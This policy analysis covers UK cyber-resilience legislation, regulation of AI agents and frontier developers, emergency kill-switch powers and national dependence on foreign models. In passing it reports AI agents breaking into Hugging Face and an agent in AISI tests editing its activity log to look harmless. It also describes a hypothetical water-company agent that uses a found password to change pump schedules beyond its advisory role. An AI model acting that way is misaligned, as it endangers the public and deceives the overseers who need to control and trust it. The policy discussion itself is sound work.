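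These duties apply whether the cause is a criminal, a flood or an AI agent. In February the Conservative technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed that reports should also say whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, including one that somebody caught in time (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). This was a good idea, because a regulator that receives reports of similar near misses from several water companies can warn the others. Eight months later, Narayan listed near-miss reporting among the changes he was considering.

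The bill's existing wording may catch some near misses, since it covers events "capable of having" a harmful effect. One peer's amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would replace those words with "likely to have". That would reduce trivial reports, but it would also give an organisation a reason not to report an agent that tried something dangerous and failed.

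### How a supplier becomes "critical"

An essential service can fail because one of its suppliers does. The bill therefore lets a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier and bring it under the rules. As introduced, it sets four conditions:

- the company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules already cover;
- it relies on computer systems to do so;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential, digital or managed service;
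- the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in some part of the country.

The regulator must tell the company what it proposes and consider its objections. Ministers told MPs that these provisions can cover smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). A ten-person firm that writes control software for half the country's reservoirs could qualify, but a large company could not qualify just by supplying their office furniture.

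Designated companies face tougher obligations, but the bill leaves most of the detail to later regulations. A company can therefore find out fairly easily whether it might be designated, but it is much harder to estimate the cost of compliance.

### The AI clause

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could better protect essential services against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". A week later the government tabled an amendment, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The accompanying factsheet is titled "Agentic AI resilience measures".

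The clause imposes no duties by itself. It allows ministers to make regulations, after consultation and with Parliament's approval, that can do four things.

Regulations could set security duties for organisations that use AI agents. For example, they might require an organisation to limit which systems an agent can reach, or to have a tested way of stopping it. The general duty to manage risk arguably requires this already, but a specific rule would be easier for a regulator to enforce and for a small water company to follow.

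**Organisations should have to notify others affected by their AI agents.** When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion itself and did not know whose agent was responsible. A duty to warn others would help most when an agent leaves one organisation's network and enters another's, but it would do little until somebody notices that the agent has left.

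**Britain should require organisations to keep evidence of what their AI agents do.** An agent can complete thousands of actions in a weekend, and the reason for any one of them may exist only in a log that the software deletes after a few days. During AISI's tests in July, an agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Good evidence rules would therefore require a copy of the log that the agent cannot change.

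**Let government experts investigate.** AISI and the NCSC are the obvious candidates. AISI examines models before release only when developers agree, so a legal power to investigate after an incident would be a considerable change.

The clause also leaves the definitions to the regulations. These will have to distinguish AI agents, such as a language model with access to a control room, from the automatic control software that companies have used for decades, such as a program that switches on a pump when a tank runs low. Ministers have a reasonable excuse for waiting, since a definition written in October 2026 might be out of date by 2028. However, Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, so peers were being asked to approve a power before they knew whom it would cover.

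According to Telecompaper, the government also committed to sharing information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This limit protects sensitive details about British infrastructure, but it could also stop a useful warning from reaching Japan or India, where companies may be running the same agents.

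### Could it reach foreign developers?

Smith thinks the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them and make them test their models. Smith argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if the model is open-weight. The government replies that the clause is not a general framework for regulating AI. Developers of the underlying models would reportedly not be covered automatically.

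These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can be outside the rules by default and still become subject to them if a regulator designates it. Applying the four conditions leads to different results for different companies.

| Company | Could a water regulator designate it? |
|---|---|
| Software firm that sells an agent to the water company | Yes, if its failure could seriously disrupt the water supply |
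| Developer that sells the water company direct access to a model on its own servers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Developer that sells access only to the software firm | No, because it does not supply the water company directly |
| Developer of an open-weight model that the water company downloaded | Very unlikely, because a failure at the developer would not stop the downloaded copy |

The third case has an exception when the software firm is itself a regulated cloud or managed service provider. The developer is then supplying a covered organisation directly, and the regulator for those providers could designate the developer. This may be the more important route to designation, because large developers sell through such companies.

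The government's reading therefore holds in the ordinary case, where a company makes a model and has done nothing else to attract a regulator's attention. Smith is right that Anthropic or OpenAI could become a critical supplier without a British office. The argument about open-weight models looks wrong, at least under the conditions for designation. The phrase "anywhere in the world" applies only if somebody in Britain depends on the company's service.

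The content of the new regulations is undecided. Because the definitions are still open, ministers could limit the regulations to operators and their immediate suppliers, or try to cover companies further up the supply chain. Most of the argument would be settled if the clause itself specified whether a developer can have duties without being designated by a regulator.

Smith also worries that regulation will slow British access to the best models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law for frontier developers when these delays happened, so they are weak evidence about this clause. But the general concern is reasonable, because a developer that fears designation could refuse to sell directly to British water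 companies, which would then have a worse tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

### Ordering an organisation to drop a supplier

The August amendments would let a senior minister tell an organisation in a critical sector to stop buying from a supplier, restrict its use of that supplier's products or services, or disable or remove equipment it has already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that the amendments adapt the powers Britain used to force Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, out of its 5G networks. The new powers would cover energy, water, transport, health, data centres, managed service providers and digital infrastructure, and ministers could add other organisations they consider essential.

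It also allows more secrecy. Ministers would have to announce that they had issued an order and to whom, but they would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy. They could forbid the recipient to discuss the order, and on national security grounds they could skip the usual step of hearing from both companies before issuing it. Parliament would learn each year how many orders ministers had issued, which sectors were affected and how many orders they had later changed or withdrawn.

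A minister could probably use this power against an AI provider if the risk was serious enough to count as one to national security. The power covers a supplier's services as well as its equipment, and access to a model is a service. Under the wording proposed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the bill's summary of its powers to give directions would refer to "a risk to national security interests" without limiting the kind of technology. However, Martin's account of the amendments does not mention AI, and the government's examples concern suppliers with ties to hostile states.

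Unlike the American export order of June, an order to a British hospital would leave the developer free to serve everyone else and would not need the developer's cooperation. A minister could even use the power against an open-weight model, by ordering every hospital and power company that runs the model to switch it off.

However, an organisation can only switch off a model if it knows it is using it. A hospital that bought a scheduling tool may not know which model the tool uses, or that the supplier changed models last month. For these orders to work quickly, operators would need an up-to-date list of the models in their products, including those their suppliers chose.

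Secrecy makes more sense when the government suspects a supplier of spying than when an AI agent is faulty. If the government thinks a manufacturer is hiding a back door in its equipment, it may not want to reveal how it knows. If an agent has started ignoring its instructions, the developer is the company best able to fix it, and other customers need to hear about the problem the same day. An order that hides the supplier's name from both would leave those customers running the same agent. The amendments allow ministers to publish when they judge it to be in the national interest, and they should normally do so after an AI failure.

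The bill could also slow an organisation's response to an order. The organisation would need written approval from the government before hiring an outside specialist to help it comply, and ministers could rely on a list from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A large power company may have the staff to remove an agent itself, but a small one would have to wait for approval before getting help.

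Some MPs wanted more drastic powers. While the bill was in the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the proposal. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers were calling for a similar "kill switch" in September.

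Closing a British data centre would not stop a model that runs in Virginia, and it could take down patient records and bank systems hosted in the same building. Closure might be justified if a dangerous agent were running there and nobody could isolate it. For most incidents, an order to disconnect one system from one organisation would do more good and much less damage.

### An agent in a water company

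Suppose a water company that serves a million people uses an AI agent to plan when its pumps run, so that it buys electricity when prices are low. A software firm supplies the agent, which it built on an American developer's model. The agent is instructed to recommend a schedule for an engineer to approve. One Sunday night the agent finds an engineer's password in a shared folder, logs in to the control system and changes the schedule itself. Pressure drops across part of a city, and a hospital has to use its reserve tanks.

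The first duty, to take proportionate security measures, applied to the company long before Sunday. Its regulator would ask why an agent that only gave advice could reach a folder containing passwords. Future AI regulations could make that question easier to settle by requiring a specific limit on the agent's access.

The engineers notice the pressure drop at 3 am on Monday and cut the agent off, which they can do without anyone's permission. If the loss of supply is serious enough to report, the company must send its first notice by 3 am on Tuesday and the fuller report by 3 am on Thursday. If the agent had hidden its changes and the engineers had blamed a faulty valve for a week, the company would have reported a valve fault on time but wouldn't have reported the agent's role until much later.

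The water company's own report goes to the regulator and the NCSC, so the hospital would not learn what happened from that report alone. Under the AI clause, regulations could require the company to warn the hospital and perhaps the software firm's other customers. Warning the other customers is probably more valuable, because another water company may have the same agent and a similar folder. But only the software firm has the full list of customers, so a duty on the water company alone would not ensure that they are all warned.

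The same difficulty applies to evidence, which is spread across three companies. The water company has the record of commands that reached its pumps, the software firm has the instructions it gave the agent, and the developer may have the model's written reasoning. Investigators need all three to work out whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. A duty to keep evidence would be of little use unless it covered all three companies, which is the best argument for letting regulators designate suppliers in this chain.

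The water regulator could designate the software firm as a critical supplier if a similar failure threatened enough people. It could not designate the developer, which has no direct dealings with the water company. The regulator for cloud and managed services might be able to designate it if its rules cover the software firm. Until a regulator designates the developer, the investigators would probably have to ask the developer for its records. AISI's good relations with developers would help, as they do before a model's release.

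A minister would have little reason to ban the supplier after one accident that involved no hostile state. That could change if the same agent caused the same kind of accident at five water companies in a week, particularly if the developer could not explain why.

Narayan said in October that the government was drawing up plans with the NCSC, AISI and the department for digital, culture, media and sport for responding when agents cause serious harm. The aim is to establish quickly what went wrong, contain the risk and support the people affected. The bill gives several bodies a role, and in this example they could easily spend the first morning working out which of them is in charge. The plan would need to settle who calls the developer at 4 am and who decides whether other water companies should switch off the agent.

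None of these duties determines who pays for the damage. The water company might try to recover its costs from the software firm, but their contract probably limits what the firm owes. In the budget of 28 October, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) calls this a potentially landmark shift. The government has not said whether it is considering a right to sue, legal duties on software makers, or both.

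## Whether Britain should regulate frontier developers by law

Britain's cyber bill puts its duties on hospitals, water companies and their suppliers. No British law makes the companies that build frontier models submit them for testing, report accidents or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Labour promised binding rules for these companies before it won the 2024 election, but it has not introduced them. In November 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs argued that Britain should not rely on the developers' goodwill alone.

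### From a manifesto promise to "wherever necessary"

Before the AI safety summit of November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It later set conditions for legislating, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The government would legislate if existing protections were no longer adequate and it had found targeted ways to improve them. It also wanted to know whether every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures properly, and whether existing legal powers could deal with the risks.

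Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that year made a similar commitment, but no such law followed, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by mid-October.

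Judged by the Conservatives' conditions, the case for a law is much stronger than it was in 2024. AISI told Andy Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement showed that voluntary testing can fail. Existing and planned powers mostly concern illegal content and the organisations that use AI. It is still unclear whether anyone has found targeted measures that would help.

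Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has avoided ruling out a law. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to him twelve days later about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne on 23 September, enclosing a *Times* article he had written that he said set out that approach. He added that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

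Narayan sounded less interested in a law at Labour's autumn conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material may face a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban.

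Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The models that worry the government mostly come from American and Chinese companies, and a British ban on training would not stop people in Britain from using them.

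### The lesson of the factory inspectors

By 12 October Narayan had taken a more balanced position. In a speech at Imperial College London, he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He noted that Britain's early factory laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He argued that protecting people from a new technology therefore meant building institutions with deep expertise as well as passing laws.

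This is a good argument against passing a law that nobody can enforce, but it does little to support relying on expertise alone. The 1833 Act that created the factory inspectors also let them enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas AISI needs the developer's agreement to get access.

AISI already gives Britain much of the expertise that Narayan considers necessary. The autumn budget added £500 million for testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). If a state needs such capacity before it can write an effective law, Britain is better prepared to write one than most countries.

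### What the MPs want

Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened a long inquiry on 13 October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

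Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government's own party, Labour, holds seven of the committee's eleven seats. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, seven of which relate directly to cyber risk.

| Gap | What happens now | What closing it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers decide whether AISI gets a model, and when | A statutory power to obtain access |
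| Independent verification | Developers choose who checks their safety claims and what the checkers see | Checks that do not depend on the developer's choice |
| Internal use | Developers set their own rules for training, in-house use and containment | Containment rules that someone can enforce |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers decide what evidence to produce | Evidence of safety before a model goes out |
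| Incident reporting | Developers decide whether to tell the government | A duty to report |
| Power to stop | Ministers can ask a developer to hold a model back | A power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Irreversible release | Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights | Stronger safeguards before publication |

Incident reporting looks like the easiest of these to put into law. A developer investigates a serious accident anyway, so reporting it promptly adds little work and delays no product. The hard part is defining an incident. OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission over RubyGems showed how a vague definition lets the developer decide what is serious. A British reporting duty should therefore cover any case in which an agent gets into someone else's system without permission, even if it does no damage.

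Rules on internal use would cover the kind of accident that testing before release misses. A duty to submit models before release would not have covered the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, but a containment rule could have. Before the test began, an inspector might have asked whether the only channel out of the test environment was secure and who would notice if a model got through it.

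Independent verification would help settle disputes like the one over METR's report on Anthropic, parts of which the company refused to show Byrne's committee. A checker with a legal right to read the whole report could have told MPs whether the withheld passages changed its conclusions, without revealing Anthropic's secrets to competitors.

Safety evidence is much harder to legislate for. If AISI is right that nobody can reliably prove current methods will work on more powerful systems, a law that demanded proof would ban those systems, while a law that accepted any evidence would create paperwork without showing that they were safe. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee lists the lack of a threshold for acceptable risk first among its ten gaps, and says the government should set one and be accountable to Parliament for it. Under the EU's code of practice,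 each developer decides for itself.

Until there is an agreed threshold for cyber risk, a sensible law would require developers to show which tests they ran, what went wrong and which risks they chose to accept. A regulator could then challenge this evidence without having to certify a frontier model as safe, which no one can do.

British law can do least about models whose release cannot be reversed. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A British rule could bind a developer that operates in Britain, but it would not stop one in Beijing from publishing its weights. Narayan made a similar point in October, saying that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". He is right about open-weight models, but his point applies much less to closed ones,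 whose developers keep control of them and want British customers.

The committee also proposes a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. New criminal offences would probably add little to Britain's cyber defences, since hacking is already a crime and a state-backed group abroad has little reason to fear prosecution in Britain. The general duty is more promising because it would apply to the companies that can change a model.

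Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law gives developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The report is mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, but this finding also matters for cyber risk, because a hospital can limit which computers an AI agent reaches but can't retrain the model.

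### Burnham's four principles

A formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027, since governments normally have two months to answer a select committee. Burnham gave something close to one on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees examine the prime minister. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the transcript. Burnham offered four principles:

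- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts, potentially working inside the companies, can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI is a force for good, and developers keep powerful models away from bad actors.

Byrne told Burnham that these echoed the committee's principles. They overlap a good deal with what the committee wants on reporting, verification and control. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation, which he hopes will produce a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At home, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The only bill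 his office said the government would pass was the cyber bill.

Burnham's own account of the danger makes this look slow. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, and organisations may simply have become quicker to suspect AI. But he also said that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed because progress was accelerating without guardrails.

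An international agreement would be much more useful than a British law, especially for open-weight models. But it would take longer, and governments would probably need national laws to carry it out. Britain could require developers to report incidents now and adjust the details once other countries agree on a common form for reports.

### Shutting down a dangerous model

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wants ministers to have emergency powers over dangerous AI systems. He proposed an "AI kill switch" in an amendment to the cyber bill and recommended that the government be able to shut down data centres when national security is at stake. Kelly reports that Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure".

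Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The AI clause they proposed in October does not appear to provide those powers.

Restricting access in Britain makes more sense than closing British data centres, because it could also cover models that run abroad. Developers would find this easier to obey than the American order of June, which depended on users' nationality. A company can usually estimate where its users are and check where they pay, so it could block users in Britain without cutting off the rest of the world, though some would get round the block by disguising their location.

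Suppose an agent used by several British power companies starts ignoring its instructions. An order to its developer could stop every copy running on the developer's servers for British customers, including copies inside products whose buyers don't know which model they contain. Ministers would not have to find each power company first. This would improve on the cyber bill, which lets them order an organisation to drop a supplier only if they know the organisation uses that supplier.

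The same order would work badly if the danger came from a jailbreak. Attackers in other countries would still have the model and could use it against British hospitals, while British security teams would lose it. Unless the developer chose to withdraw the model everywhere, the order might leave Britain worse protected. Usually only the United States or China can order a worldwide shutdown, and only of a model that one of its own companies controls. Neither can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

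An emergency power is therefore worth having mainly for loss of control. It should come with the safeguards that would have made the Fable 5 order fairer, such as written reasons and an expiry date. A minister might still act on a false alarm, but the developer and its customers would know from the written reasons what they had to disprove.

### Would compulsion cost AISI its access?

AISI gets more from developers than a law might secure. Anthropic, for example, has shared unreleased configurations and data from its filters. A minister drafting a right of access might not think to ask for all of this, and a company that felt coerced might share only what the law required.

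AISI could also lose staff if that relationship ended. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and with attracting top technical people to government, even though private companies pay more. Early access to the most advanced models is presumably part of the attraction. Byrne's committee agrees that voluntary cooperation and talent made AISI's work possible, and says Britain must protect both.

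A legal minimum would not stop developers from offering more, and AISI's tests would still help them improve their safeguards. Banks tell their supervisors a great deal that no rule specifically requires, partly because they expect to deal with the same officials for years.

The European evidence for regulating developers by law is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the European Commission's AI Office documents that it found insufficient, possibly because companies share less with a body that can fine them. However, the office could then demand more, whereas Britain's AISI could only have asked again.

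The committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI to address the problem of trust. Britain divides aviation oversight in a similar way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to examine wreckage and question witnesses, but it investigates to prevent future accidents and does not punish anyone. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. By analogy, AISI could have a right to see models while another body issued orders and fines.

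This would work only with clear rules on what AISI passes to the regulator. If AISI passed on everything, developers would treat the two bodies as one and become guarded with both. But with no reporting at all, AISI might find that a model attacks strangers and the regulator would not know. One solution would be to require AISI to report dangers above a set level of severity, and to tell the developer whenever it did so. Less serious findings would stay between AISI and the company, as they mostly do now.

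### Does cooperation work without a threat of law?

British businesses have generally been slow to volunteer, as the poor response to the Cyber Resilience Pledge showed. Frontier developers have been much more willing, but they get more in return, including free expert testing and public approval from the government.

It is hard to say how developers would behave if they expected no law, because Britain has hardly tried it, except perhaps in AISI's first months. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee said in 2024 that it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get access to unreleased models. Access improved after Labour promised binding rules. That fits the view that the threat of a law helps, though AISI was also new in 2024 and had less to offer developers than it has today.

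If the threat of legislation matters, Narayan weakened it by dismissing the idea of a bill for its own sake. The government could restore it with little effort by publishing a draft law and a list of the events that would lead ministers to introduce it. One such event might be a developer giving a new model to outside users without offering it to AISI. Sunak's government set conditions of this kind, but they were so vague that ministers could always say they had not been met.

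Developers have made the threat of regulation look less hostile. Anthropic has called for regulation that binds all its competitors equally, which would protect a careful company from rivals that cut corners. But supporting regulation in general is easier than accepting a particular demand. Four days after Burnham told MPs that even the laboratories wanted intervention, Anthropic refused to give Byrne's committee the unredacted METR report.

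Relying on persuasion can also bring a government too close to the companies it is trying to influence. In her September letter, Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, much of it involving AI. Clifford had also been an AI adviser to the prime minister. Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether he might share commercially valuable information, intentionally or not.

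Her letter offers no evidence that Anthropic received favours. But voluntary arrangements depend heavily on people whom both ministers and developers trust, and a developer can offer those people well-paid jobs. Regulators also hire from industry and lose staff to it, so written duties would not remove this problem, but they would make it easier for Parliament to see whether an official had excused a company's breach.

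### Can the rules keep pace?

More than a year after the government introduced the cyber bill, there was still no report of royal assent. If frontier models' capabilities double every four months, as AISI estimated in April, they grow about eightfold in a year. A law that described dangerous abilities in detail could easily be out of date before it came into force.

This objection is stronger against some of the committee's proposals than others. A technical threshold for dangerous hacking ability would soon be out of date. A list of required tests would too, since the best models became almost too capable for AISI's cyber ranges within weeks. A duty to report a break-in would last longer because it does not depend on how the model works. Rights of access, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop a dangerous system would also last.

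A general duty to prevent harm could cover some of the rest. British employers have had such a duty for workplace safety since 1974. They must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and what counts as practicable changes as better equipment becomes available. A developer under a similar duty would have to strengthen its containment as its models improved, without Parliament having to specify each new precaution.

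The drawback is that frontier developers would have almost no guidance or court decisions to show them what the duty means, whereas employers have decades of both. An uncertain developer might hold back a useful model out of caution, or decide that nobody could prove its precautions inadequate. AISI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what it considers good practice for containing an agent during a test, including the lessons of its own accident in July.

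Parliament could also put the technical details in regulations, which ministers can change faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The committee wants regulation to become more flexible for this reason. But ministers have to be willing to use the powers Parliament gives them. They have not used their powers under the Crime and Policing Act, which suggests that Parliament's slowness is only partly to blame for the delay.

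### Does a British order bind a company abroad?

Most companies that make the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond what the committee calls Britain's "jurisdictional reach", so British officials can't enter a laboratory in San Francisco or seize its servers.

Governments regulate foreign companies by setting conditions on access to customers. Britain's medicines regulator, for example, inspects factories abroad that make drugs for British patients, and a manufacturer that refuses inspection may lose the right to sell in Britain. Parliament could similarly make proper containment and incident reporting conditions of selling a frontier model in Britain. Smith objects to British powers that reach AI companies anywhere in the world, but these conditions would apply only to companies that chose to do business in Britain.

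Some developers would be easier to reach than the committee's description suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other American developers have British offices and staff. Narayan himself claimed success in dealing with a foreign technology owner in his October speech. After describing a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, he said that he and a colleague had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and seen the British position "upheld in practice".

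That precedent may not carry over to cyber risk, because opening an unreleased model to inspection exposes a company's most valuable secrets, whereas removing one abusive feature does it little harm. Britain is also a smaller market than the United States or the EU, so a developer might sell its best model here later, or not at all. British companies would then lack a useful defensive tool. Ministers can make this less likely by asking for information that a developer already has to give the European Commission, and by accepting the same forms.

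The law's effect would depend as much on its wording as on the size of the British market. If the duty to offer a model to AISI began only when that model went on sale in Britain, it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic first released it, because only American organisations received it. Parliament could avoid this by applying the duty to any company that already sells frontier models in Britain, starting when the company first gives a new model to outside users anywhere. Anthropic would then have had to choose between offering Mythos 5.1 to AISI and risking its existing British business.

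Even this wording would not settle a conflict with Washington. A British duty would give a developer a legal reason to refuse if the White House asked it to withhold a model from foreign governments, but the developer would almost certainly obey a Commerce Department export order backed by criminal penalties. Britain would then need either an exemption from the order or an agreement with the United States on who tests the model and when.

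## Countries that do not host the developers

Britain depends heavily on decisions made in Washington, even though it has more to offer a frontier developer than most countries do, including AISI's skilled testers. Most governments are in a weaker position. About 90% of frontier AI's computing power is under American or Chinese control, and the fifty highest-ranked models all come from the two countries, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

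### What a government can bargain with

A government can set conditions for companies that sell in its market, which works best when developers strongly want to keep access to that market. It can also regulate the organisations that run AI on its territory. This works in any country, but it doesn't let the government influence how a model is built or released.

A country that does not host the developer can also bargain with the government that does. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the world's advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC, and that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Both facts give other countries leverage, but it is hard to use in a dispute over access to a model. The Netherlands would hurt one of its most important companies if it withheld machines, and most countries have nothing comparable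 to withhold. Foreign revenue gives developers a reason to lobby for their overseas customers, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from shutting those customers out in June 2026.

### Access to AI as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argued in August 2026 that this dependence had become a matter of national security. They think frontier models are becoming an important tool for defending a country's networks, and the June shutdown showed that the host government can take them away within days. Attackers would still have nearly equivalent models after such a cutoff, because they can download open-weight models or sign up for ordinary commercial accounts under false names.

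The host government can also restore access selectively, as it did in June when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It could therefore require a country to give something in return, such as limiting its technology ties with China or buying American equipment, to keep using the models.

The least certain part of the argument is how much defenders need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, and they call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate". In the British government's scanning pilots, many models at or near the frontier performed about equally well. A country would probably cope with losing access to the leading model for a few weeks, but losing it for a year while attackers' tools kept improving would be much more serious.

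### The proposed remedies

Building a national frontier model is unrealistic for most countries. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a country that could just afford one today would need about twelve times as much money in two years. Matching an older model quickly gets cheaper, because better methods halve the computing needed roughly every eight months. A determined country can therefore match last year's frontier models, but it may still face attackers who have newer ones.

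Woodward and Rogoyski recommend buying more modest forms of independence.

| What a country can buy | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computing capacity to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Legal control over data, and powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
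| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Neglect by the global market |
| Testing teams and skilled operators | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use the available models |

Britain has committed £2 billion to increasing its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and it has the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test models. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

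They also want organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each producing country, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. A British ministry is unlikely to send sensitive work to a company's servers in China, so this probably means using an American service and keeping a downloaded model in reserve. The downloaded model has to be set up in advance. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run that model, which a small hospital trust could not set up on the day of a shutdown.

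Woodward and Rogoyski recommend diplomacy for the remaining risk. They say dependent countries should ask for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. They ask producing countries to legislate openly and to preserve access for allied cyber agencies and essential services when restricting everyone else.

Their own comparison with satellite navigation shows the limits of such promises. Europe spent billions on its Galileo system because the United States, despite their long alliance, could deny it GPS in a crisis. An American promise about AI would probably be no more reliable in an emergency, but it could still prevent a repeat of June, when trusted defenders waited two weeks for an exemption.

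### Is the danger overstated?

One objection to controls on AI is that they will fail anyway because capable models spread freely. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that controls can take time to fail, and a country shut out for months would suffer in the meantime. That is a good answer, but the harm would be roughly limited by how quickly open-weight models catch up. If they trail the leading models by half a year, a country that loses access falls about half a year behind, provided it has the computers to run them.

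Another objection is that AI's hacking ability may level off, so an older model would stay good enough for longer. They thought it unwise to plan on that, and progress since August supports their view. Moonshot's newest model solves more than twice as many tasks on the company's exploit test as the one it released in July.

The June order no longer looks like a one-off. Woodward and Rogoyski expected governments to reuse a power they had once demonstrated. The White House later asked developers to keep new models from AISI, which had a similar effect on an ally. The request was not an order, and Washington reportedly reversed it in October.

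### Do Europe's own rules keep models out?

Governments can also lose access because of their own laws. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

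One study found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The study found 68 cases, which matches the two percentages if a model delayed or withheld in both places counts twice.

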